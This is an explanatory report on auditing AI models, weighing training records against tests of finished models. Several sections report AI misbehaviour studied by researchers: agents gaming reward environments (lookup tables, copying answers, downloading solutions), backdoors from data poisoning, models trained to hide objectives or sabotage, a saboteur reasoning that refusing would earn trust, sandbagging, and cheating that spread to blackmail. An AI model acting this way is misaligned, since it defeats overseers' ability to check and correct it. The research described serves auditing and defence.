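He presents the design as a list of problems to solve, not a finished system. Companies already have hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features. The method also would not catch small training runs, and once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetected. Three years later, Brundage and colleagues still thought AAL-4, the assurance level that would need such tamper-evident records, was out of reach.

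### A few bad documents among a billion

Even if the auditor knows for certain which documents the developer used, somebody still has to find out what is in them. As with the search for exposed reasoning, if a random sample of 3,000 documents contains no harmful ones, the auditor can be 95% confident only that less than about 0.1% of the corpus is harmful. A corpus of a billion documents could therefore still contain almost a million harmful ones.

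That may be good enough for some purposes. If a developer filters out offensive text to make a chatbot more polite, a few hundred thousand missed documents may make no noticeable difference. But in 2025, researchers reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in the language models they tested. A sample of 3,000 from a billion documents would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would need to sample about 12 million documents, and would then have to recognise the poisoned one. The finding may not apply to every model, but it means that a low rate of bad documents is weak evidence that a model is safe from deliberate tampering.

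Repeating segments of training would not help either. If the poisoned documents are in the declared dataset, the segments that contain them will repeat perfectly, because the developer did train on them. If somebody added the documents without declaring them, 250 would probably be too few to change the parameters by more than the tolerance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect small additions, including those that implant hidden behaviours or break copyright.

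An auditor could search all billion documents by computer for something specific, such as a phrase that might trigger the behaviour. That works only if the auditor knows roughly what to look for. In some cases the auditor might do better to restrict who can add data, and check that every document came from an approved source.

These checks all require the developer to reveal its data, code and parameters to someone. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data, then send the tests to the developer to run on the real ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer first hand over only hashes of its files, then supply the files on a secure, disconnected computer that both sides trust.

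### What a reinforcement learning run leaves behind

Choi and colleagues' method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training and the developer cannot hash that data beforehand. The developer can still commit in advance to the starting checkpoint, the tasks, the grader code and the settings, and keep records of the rest.

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides a reinforcement learning run into five stages: setting it up, collecting the model's attempts, computing rewards, updating the parameters and evaluating the result. The middle three stages repeat, so an error in one round affects the attempts in the next.

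Avalon-M1, the model that Zarov and colleagues trained to work as a team of agents, shows what a developer can record at these stages. A server separate from the software that runs the agents stores the exact tokens the model wrote, which agent wrote them, the probability the model gave each token, and which answer earned each reward.

In principle, an auditor could use such records to check each part of the loop:

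- To check that the model wrote an attempt, load the checkpoint from that time and see whether it gives the logged tokens the same probabilities, apart from numerical noise.
- To check the rewards, run the graders again on the saved attempts.
- To check the update, repeat it with the logged attempts and rewards, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

Avalon-M1 would be a convenient case because its reinforcement learning took only 200 steps. The model has 120 billion parameters, so a checkpoint at two bytes per parameter would take up 240 gigabytes, and checkpoints for all 200 steps would take up 48 terabytes. That would fit on a few hard disks, but an auditor who wanted to repeat the updates would also need other saved values.

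Some features of training complicate verification. Zarov and colleagues let an attempt continue while the model was being updated, so different versions of the model may have written the attempt's beginning and end. The log would have to show where each version took over. Some tasks used another language model as the grader, which might mark the same attempt differently a second time. A program also chose the order of the tasks during training, partly according to how quickly the rewards were changing, so the auditor would have to recompute its choices from earlier results.

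### Checks on Avalon-M1's training records

General Reasoning, the company that trained Avalon-M1, used its records to look for faults in the training. Every one to three days, staff examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across the 147 environments. They extracted any errors from each session, the reason it ended, and the results of every action the agents took, including any rewards. They then ran four kinds of check.

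In one check, the staff searched for events that should never happen, such as an environment accepting more results after a session had ended. Checks like this are easy to turn into audit criteria because the acceptable number of such events is zero. The staff also measured how many sessions failed for technical reasons, and searched the agents' actions for suspicious patterns, such as attempts to read the grader's files. Finally, they looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and reconstructed what the agents did in the three best sessions in each environment.

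Looking at the best sessions is a good way to find cheating, since a successful cheat tends to get a high score. But an auditor can't tell from them how common cheating is. Three sessions from each environment come to at most 441, and the staff did not choose them at random. To estimate how often the graders rewarded bad work, an auditor would also need a random sample.

By the end of the run, the company had made 305 fixes across 114 sets of environment code. In 60 environments, the agents could see some form of the correct answer, often in their feedback. Other environments gave marks for doing almost nothing. In one, the agents had to build a program that runs code in the WebAssembly format. An agent that printed "error" every time scored 28.74, or 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of the 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

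Some of the cheating took much more effort. In another environment, the agents had to write a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table. The environment's designers had expected this and tried to prevent it by changing the names and spacing in the test programs, but the agent made a table that ignored both. The agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. When the company changed the test programs more thoroughly, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

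Fixing one fault sometimes led the agents to exploit another. After the company removed the solutions to some programming tasks from the projects' stored history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or the solution from the internet instead. The average score was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others. An auditor who checked only that the company had removed the solutions from the history would have missed the downloads.

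Zarov and colleagues report that they first found many kinds of fault by examining the agents' attempts, not by reviewing code. An outside auditor should therefore ask for the attempts as well as the grader code. The auditor would also need to know that nobody had altered the records. The agents could change almost any file on the computers where they worked, including some of the tools for checking their work, so the company logged their actions elsewhere. That protects the log from the agents, but not from the company's staff.

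### When the record is true and the training is bad

All the methods for verifying a run check whether it happened as the developer says, not whether it was a good way to train a model. If the developer of the WebAssembly environment had never noticed the fault, an auditor could have repeated every update, obtained the same parameters and truthfully reported that the record was correct.

A reward can also match what its designers wrote and still produce bad results. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts which provoked angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learnt of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who read the objective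 earlier might have asked the company to justify the weighting, but could not have said that the company had recorded it falsely.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide for engineers, describes a case in which one reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. The consequences can go beyond wasted computing. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learnt to exploit their rewards in coding tasks later attempted sabotage.

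Good practice can make a run harder to verify. General Reasoning changed its environments throughout training to fix faults, and added some that became available only after the run had started. If it had given an auditor hashes of its files on the first day, they would not have matched the files it was using by the end. Leaving the faults alone would have kept the record simpler but made the model worse. An auditor should allow changes during a run, as long as the developer logs each one with its date, its reason and the hashes of the old and new files.

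Developers can make part of the judgement about quality checkable. Zarov and colleagues now test that trivial answers, such as an empty file or the same reply every time, score close to zero. Auditors could require that, in every environment, no answer on a list of trivial ones earns more than 1% of the best honest score. The WebAssembly environment would have failed this test, because a trivial answer earned 75%. The compiler environment might have passed, because the table that beat it was not a trivial answer.

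## Is testing the finished model enough?

Accurate records do not show that the training was good, so an auditor could instead skip the records, test the finished model, and judge the developer by the results.

### The case for judging results

A model harms people through what it does, such as the advice it gives, the code it writes and the files it deletes. Apart from breaches of privacy or copyright, the data and rewards used to train it harm nobody until it acts. Regulators test cars in much the same way. They crash a car into a barrier and measure the forces on a dummy, without needing to know how the factory welded the doors.

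Rules about training are also useful only if following them produces a better model, and researchers often cannot tell whether it will. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, but did not show which reward or dataset caused this. A rule based on a wrong guess about the cause would cost money and might make models worse.

Finally, rules about training go out of date, as the capAI checklist did. But a rule that a model must not help anyone culture a pathogen applies however the developer trained the model.

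These arguments are good, and they are strongest when the auditor knows what fault to look for and can recreate the conditions in which it appears. A crash test works because engineers know what a crash is. It is less clear what an auditor should do about a fault that nobody has thought of, or one that appears only in situations the auditor did not try. Researchers have studied this problem by deliberately giving models a fault and asking other people to find it.

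### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not this helped the user. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others they had never rewarded it for exploiting, for example by recommending bottled water too often. They also trained it to keep its objective secret.

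Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had learnt it. Three teams could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only black-box access and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, studied the model's internal activity, and tried to trick the model into revealing what it had learnt.

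This result from only four teams is weak evidence that auditors need to see training data, although it is often taken as proof. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. The teams may also have differed in skill. The three winners had both the parameters and the data, so their success does not show which of the two they needed. They could not repeat the game with different access because they already knew the answer.

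### Repeating the game with AI auditors

An AI agent can play an auditing game as often as researchers like, since each new copy starts without knowing the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three such agents. One of them played the game devised by Marks and colleagues, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and studying its internal activity. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

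The researchers concluded that the keys to winning were tools for studying internal activity and a search engine that finds training documents by meaning. An agent that notices the odd advice about bottled water can search for documents on the subject and may find one that explains the advice. The researchers also used this game while developing the agent, so it might succeed less often on a model it was not designed around.

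Their other two agents worked from the model's behaviour. One wrote tests for a behaviour it already had a description of, and its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other looked for any worrying behaviour and found seven of the ten that the researchers had planted, though a person had to read many transcripts to confirm them. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but testing for a known behaviour seems easier than searching for unknown ones.

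Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours for *AuditBench*, because one hidden objective is not much to judge auditing tools by. The 14 behaviours include flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes four versions of each behaviour.

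An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Its average success rates included these:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | Has the model continue a piece of text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
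| Assisted prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Reports on conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the assisted versions, a second model writes many varied prompts for the investigator. All three work with black-box access, and they outperformed every tool that used the model's internal activity. This is good evidence for testing behaviour and a reason to be cautious about assuming that more access always helps. Honesty steering, for instance, often led models to report faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

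But none of the tools let the investigator search the training data, so the experiment does not show whether searching it would have helped more. In one case, the investigator succeeded by glimpsing the data indirectly. It asked the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers to write users' messages, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the tool for generating users' messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

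Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. This makes it difficult to interpret an audit that finds nothing. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden trait of this sort, one failed search should lower that chance to about 11% for the easiest type, but only to about 16% for the hardest. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer trained the model cannot tell which figure is closer.

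The rates may be too optimistic for real models, because narrow fine-tuning on one behaviour can leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually over a long training run. An auditor who reports ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, also still has to find out which one is right.

### Saboteurs and suspicious models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic conducts before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was trying to sabotage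 the company.

The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts usually identified the sabotage, but the agent lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. If 20 of the 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is still only about 2.08. A behaviour criterion for rare but serious acts should therefore limit how many transcripts may exceed a given score, instead of limiting the average.

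Treutlein and colleagues had not trained these saboteurs to hide, but one of them still could have misled a less thorough tester. During the audit, a supposed employee pressed it to release another model without authorisation, and it refused. Its reasoning before the refusal included its hidden goal, the possibility that the request was a test, and the idea that refusing might earn it trust for later sabotage. A tester who saw only the answer would have recorded good behaviour, so the auditor had to be able to read the reasoning, and the reasoning had to be honest.

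*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that models, when asked, can distinguish tests from real use well above chance. But in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least 93.9% of responses from each of six open-weight models showed no sign of this awareness. Deliberate underperformance can also be harder to catch than open sabotage. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the investigators could not reliably distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from harmless ones.

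### When cheating in training spreads

A fault that an auditor finds in a finished model may have begun as a different fault in training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learnt to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to share their developers' aims. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers from the same year, describes a milder case. A version of o3-mini that learnt to cheat on software tests became more deceptive about its use of tools as training continued, while a comparison model became less so.

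*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat. The model could stop the program before the tests ran, or write in the expected answers without solving the problem. By the end of training, the models that learnt to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time.

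Jose and Stastny then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to give it more influence. A separate auditor model also held long conversations with the models to provoke other bad behaviour. Misbehaviour increased as the models learnt to cheat, and their combined scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five training runs. Models that never learnt to cheat showed no such increase.

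An auditor who had examined the rewards could have found the cause before the misbehaviour spread. But the next part of the experiment supports judging results. Jose and Stastny trained other models on the same tasks but told them that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models cheated too, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learnt to cheat. A training criterion that limited improperly rewarded attempts would fail both sets of models equally, so the auditor would have to test behaviour to find out which were dangerous. Such instructions may not always work, though. Jose and Stastny mention another group that repeated the original experiment and found no measurable benefit.

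They also tried to teach the model the same lesson before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. At first this seemed to work. The model spoke favourably of cheating, applied the idea to related questions, and kept to it when someone argued against it. But after learning to cheat, the four models trained on these documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and even the best of them did worse than all five trained without the documents.

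This supports both sides of the argument. A rule requiring developers to use such documents would have seemed sensible but made the models worse. But tests run just after the model was trained on the documents would also have been misleading, because its answers did not show how it would respond to further training. The same could happen when a developer fine-tunes a model that has already passed an audit.

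### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data, like behaviour, can mislead auditors. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a "student", a second copy of the original model, on the numbers. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Students could also pick up broader misbehaviour from the numbers a misbehaving teacher produced, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. They named the effect subliminal learning.

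An auditor who read all of those sequences would have found nothing about owls. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) obtained a similar result with ordinary sentences. They told a small OpenAI model to love dolphins and to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers removed any that contained suspicious words. Fine-tuning a student model on the paraphrases increased its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, compared with a student trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been told to love dolphins. The increase was still 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins.

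The effect was much less reliable for other animals. It was 11.1 points for eagles but under 3 for elephants and wolves, and Gisler and colleagues could not rule out chance for owls. The effect may also depend on how the developer fine-tunes the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

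Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. After one fine-tuning run, a model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with none. An auditor using the wrong prompt could easily miss the trait. So training evidence may be useful even to an auditor who intends to judge only behaviour, because it can help them decide which conditions to test.

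It is too early to dismiss the effect as a quirk of one training method. Nief and colleagues studied open models, but some of the strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. The proof does not guarantee that a full training run will produce a noticeable trait.

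Auditors also have other training evidence besides the data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the changes that training makes to the parameters. They have one teacher produce several datasets for different tasks, and fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each. The skills that the copies learn vary from task to task, but a trait that the teacher passes on should change them all in much the same way. Their estimate of the direction of that common change is:

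û = S⁻¹Δ̄ ÷ ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters, and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the parts of Δ̄ that vary a lot, and dividing by the length ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖ leaves only a direction.

Suppose three datasets change a model by 2, 6 and 10 units in the direction of some skill, and by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units in the direction of a hidden trait. The average change is 6 for the skill and 1 for the trait, and the variances are about 10.7 and 0.02. Because the two changes are uncorrelated, applying the inverse covariance matrix S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. This gives about 0.56 for the skill and 50 for the trait, so the trait now stands out instead of the skill. An auditor can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts to talk about.

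Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way without specifying what to look for. They describe the method as a screening procedure because it always finds some direction, even when there is no trait. It also requires several datasets from the same teacher and the model's parameters before and after training. Gisler and colleagues suggest a simpler approach of tracking which model produced the data and testing that model for undesirable traits. An auditor could start by checking records of where the data came from, then test the teacher's behaviour.

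### Inferring a fact about training from outside

A model's behaviour can sometimes reveal what its developer did in training. Many companies say they do not train on documents that business customers upload. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) propose a way for an outsider to check whether a company has used such documents in reinforcement learning. The canaries that Carlini and colleagues planted work because a model memorises text, but reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model responds. When Chen and colleagues planted random text in documents, they could barely do better than guessing whether the model had been trained on them.

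Their auditor instead tries to teach the model a habit. Using ordinary accounts, the auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and asks questions about them, with an instruction to insert an odd string of capital letters in the answer if the marker appears. The auditor then tends to give better ratings to answers that contain the string. If the company trains on the documents together with the ratings, the model should learn to associate the marker with the string. If the company leaves the documents out, the model has no marker to learn from.

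After the company has updated its model, the auditor uses new documents and calculates:

score = average of [log p(string | document with marker) − log p(string | same document without marker)]

The auditor needs the probabilities that the model gives to each token, but not the parameters or training data. Only some companies provide these probabilities. Without them, an auditor could count how often the string appears in the model's answers, but would need to ask many more questions.

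To test the method, Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models for each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without. On the first task, they detected 67% of the models trained on the documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. On the second, they detected 60% with the same rate of false alarms. These estimates are rough, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. The average score on the first task was about 0.08, which means the marker made the string only about 8% more likely.

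These error rates are too high to justify accusing a company. If 10 out of 100 companies broke their promise, the method would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag nine honest ones. But a flag could give a regulator a reason to ask for a company's training logs, which would show much more reliably whether it broke its promise.

The auditor would also need to contribute about 1% of the training examples. Chen and colleagues cite reinforcement learning datasets of about 31,000 and 144,000 examples, so the auditor would contribute about 310 or 1,440. When the planted examples made up only 0.1% of the data, the signal nearly vanished. A company might also filter out many of the planted examples or dilute them with other data, and Chen and colleagues have not tested whether the method would still work. The largest model they tested had about two billion parameters.

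The method is also difficult to use on a real product. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold using 50 models they knew had not trained on the documents, but an outside auditor has only the company's model and nothing to compare it with. The auditor might solve this by inventing many marker-and-string pairs, planting one chosen at random, and checking whether it scores higher than the others. This is the same idea as exposure, but someone would have to test whether it works for habits.

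### Which evidence answers which question

The experiments do not support choosing behaviour criteria or training criteria for everything. The better choice depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Question | What can answer it now |
|---|---|
| Does the model do a specified harmful thing under conditions the auditor can recreate? | Behaviour tests |
| Did the developer follow its own rules for graders, data and training runs? | Training records, checked against the files and the model |
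| Did the developer train on documents it promised to leave out? | Training records; behaviour may give grounds for suspicion |
| Where did a known fault come from? | Training records to find possible causes, then comparison runs to test them |
| Does the model have a serious fault that nobody has named? | Neither reliably, though searching both behaviour and training data improves the chances |
| Will the model still behave well after more training? | Neither |
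| Would it behave differently if it were certain that nobody was testing it? | Neither reliably |

For the first question, a developer that meets a well-designed behaviour criterion should not also have to prove that it used a particular training method, because the auditor has already measured what matters and a rule about the method would mostly add cost.

The case for training criteria is stronger when a failure would be serious and tests might miss it. A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully, which a car in a crash test cannot do. A rule that limits faulty rewards or keeps graders from seeing the model's reasoning gives some protection even if tests don't catch the model misbehaving. Such a rule may be mistaken, as Jose and Stastny's documents were, so developers should test it with comparison runs on smaller models before anyone makes it compulsory.

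## What happened when such audits were carried out?

Most published accounts of real audits concern systems much narrower than a frontier language model. In 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca commissioned an audit of how it governed AI. Researchers in Australia audited a hip-fracture detector with a modified version of SMACTR, and since 2023 New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software. Of these, only the AstraZeneca audit applied a criterion for training, which was so vague that any company could meet it.

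### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca published ethics principles for data and AI in November 2020. A year later, outside auditors spent 14 weeks examining whether the company followed them. Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months inside the company, where they sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, and they report what they saw in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. They acknowledge that AstraZeneca's funding of Mökander's doctoral research limits their independence.

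AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and an outside firm conducted it. The auditors reviewed the company's structures and processes, then looked at selected AI projects in more depth. Even for those projects, they relied on interviews and sample documents and did not review code, datasets or model outputs in detail. This surprised some staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

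The criteria came from the company's own principles, which a compliance document broke down into more specific statements. Schiff and colleagues (2024) note that with little regulation to draw on, auditors often use a firm's principles, industry standards or best practices as criteria.

One of AstraZeneca's statements was that teams should train AI systems on robust, inclusive datasets, but in the published principle the company promised only to "endeavour" to use them. A team that trained a model on patients from a single hospital could therefore say that it had looked for others. The auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their data. The answers and documents could support a record check and part of a procedure check, but nobody compared them with the data.

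The auditors got less far with systems bought from suppliers. When asked about the training data for one system, an employee answered, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its rules only to systems it builds itself, staff may send the most sensitive projects to outside partners. They suggest adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions and contracts. A contract might oblige the supplier to provide a datasheet and let an auditor sample the training data. The best time to ask for these terms is before signing, because the supplier still wants the sale.

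The auditors also depended on the business to tell them which projects to examine, because AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems. Staff disagreed about what belonged in one. One manager insisted that his team did no AI, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical methods. The company settled such disputes with examples instead of a definition. An automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial was in scope, but a statistical test in ordinary data analysis was not. The examples were practical for managers, but an auditor could not use them to check whether anyone had left out a project.

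Like Raji and colleagues, the auditors preferred open-ended questions to yes/no checklists. One auditor said the richest information came from listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions. Open-ended questions are good for discovering problems but make results harder to compare, as in any risk audit. Mökander and Floridi think measurements in such an audit should mainly start a discussion about values and design, not decide whether a system is ethical.

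The audit took about 2,000 person-hours, or roughly one person's working year. Preparing for it took about eight working years, with about four full-time staff working on AI governance throughout 2020 and 2021. Some of the benefit came before the audit began, as managers started discussing the principles with their teams, and departments set up procedures they could show the auditors. But some parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document when the audit took place.

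Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any of AstraZeneca's AI systems behaved better after the audit. They conclude that an audit of processes can verify claims about a company's quality management, but not claims about how a system that keeps learning will affect people over time.

### A hip-fracture detector

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, had access to the model they audited, which detects fractures near the top of the thigh bone in X-rays. It was trained on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. Several of the researchers had helped to build the model, so this was an internal audit, but they published the results and the full analysis of possible failures.

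They first compared the model with 13 doctors on 400 new images from the same hospital, half of them showing fractures. The model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, which was better than any of the doctors. They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy hip. The AUC was 0.994 for the model and 0.969 for the five radiologists who worked with diagnostic-quality screens. On 81 images from Stanford University's hospital in California, the model's AUC was 0.980.

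But a hospital also has to decide how high a score should count as a fracture. The researchers had set this threshold at 0.62 before they tried the Stanford images. With the same threshold, the model performed very differently there:

| Images | Threshold | Fractures detected | Healthy hips correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide | 0.62 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford | 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% |
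| Stanford | 0.0001, chosen afterwards | 97.4% | 87.8% |

The model still ranked the Stanford images well, but it gave many fractures scores below 0.62. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that missing a quarter of fractures would make the model clinically unusable at Stanford unless somebody adjusted the threshold.

This shows why it matters to fix a criterion in advance. If the researchers had chosen the threshold after seeing the Stanford results, they could have truthfully reported that the model detected 97% of fractures, but a hospital that installed it with the original threshold would have missed one in four.

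The researchers audited the model using a version of SMACTR that *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted for medicine. They mapped the model and the hospital's procedures, analysed how each might fail, and compared the model's performance across groups of patients and types of fracture. A radiologist then looked at every error and found that many involved abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. The researchers went back through the 400 images and found six with such abnormalities. The model had got half of these wrong, compared with 2.5% of all the images.

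Six images are too few for a firm conclusion. If three of the six are wrong, the true error rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that this analysis is meant to find possible dangers, not to prove them. That is reasonable, because a hospital can take a precaution, such as having a doctor check these patients' X-rays promptly, long before anyone has collected enough cases to be sure.

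The radiologist also found that the model had missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would have seen easily. Maps of the areas that influenced the model suggested that it concentrated on the inner edge of the bone. In this X-ray, the broken pieces might have lined up there to look like an intact curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that such maps are unreliable and that one error proves little.

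#### How much of the training they examined

According to Liu and colleagues, the hip-fracture auditor had the model, the validation and test images, and documents about its development and testing. They consider the complete training data "a low priority" for an audit, because a model can make almost no errors on its training images and still do badly on new ones. They prefer a datasheet, which may show that some group of patients is underrepresented.

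This makes more sense for finding errors than for explaining them. To explain the errors on bones with Paget's disease, an auditor would first need to know how many such bones were among the 45,786 training images. A datasheet would give that number only if its writers had counted them. If there were very few, the team could add more and train a second version to see whether the errors became rarer. The published audit does not include an effect check of this kind, though one should be feasible for a model this small.

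Even simple counts of the training data can be useful. The researchers had removed 18,981 of 69,344 hip images because they showed metal implants, so the model cannot assess patients with implants. Nobody could check whether the model worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups, because the hospital's data lacked patients' race and ethnicity.

In another example from Liu and colleagues, brain scans from different hospitals look different for reasons unrelated to disease. If one hospital supplies scans mostly from sick patients and another mostly from healthy ones, a model may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. A checkable training criterion could guard against this by requiring, for example, that the share of scans showing the disease at each hospital in the training set be within five percentage points of the overall share. An auditor could check this in minutes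 using only a list of scans with their labels and sources.

The medical audit has no such criteria and no pass mark. The auditor scores each risk for severity and frequency, each from 1 to 4 in the hip-fracture audit. A frequency of 4 means several times a day, and 1 means at most once in six months. The combined score determines which risks to deal with first. Liu and colleagues call this score arbitrary and warn against using it as a cutoff for acceptable risk. The developer and the hospital decide what to do about the results. The developer can retrain the model or change its threshold, and the hospital can add human checks, restrict the model's use or stop using it.

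### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City has a much more definite rule, Local Law 144. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless they ensure that a bias audit has been done and give the required notices. The audit must be independent and less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary.

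The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 30 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median as its selection rate.

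Any two auditors who start with the same list of applicants should get 0.75, whereas they could easily disagree about what counts as "inclusive datasets". Federal agencies use the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.75, or even 0.3, can keep using it after publishing the number. For the employer, the law is therefore mostly a record check of whether a recent audit exists and is public.

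#### How the ratio can mislead

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every such audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. They identified problems with missing information about applicants, unclear aggregation of data, the use of test data, and measures that did not reflect how employers used the tools. Some invented figures show how much these problems can matter:

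- **Missing information:** A tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the true ratio is only 0.73.
- **Aggregation:** One employer's tool selects 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another's selects 40 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women. Each has a ratio of 0.5 for the group it disfavours, but an auditor who combines the two sets of applicants will report a perfect 1.
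- **The median:** Among 100 men and 100 women, 50 of each score above the median, which also gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11.

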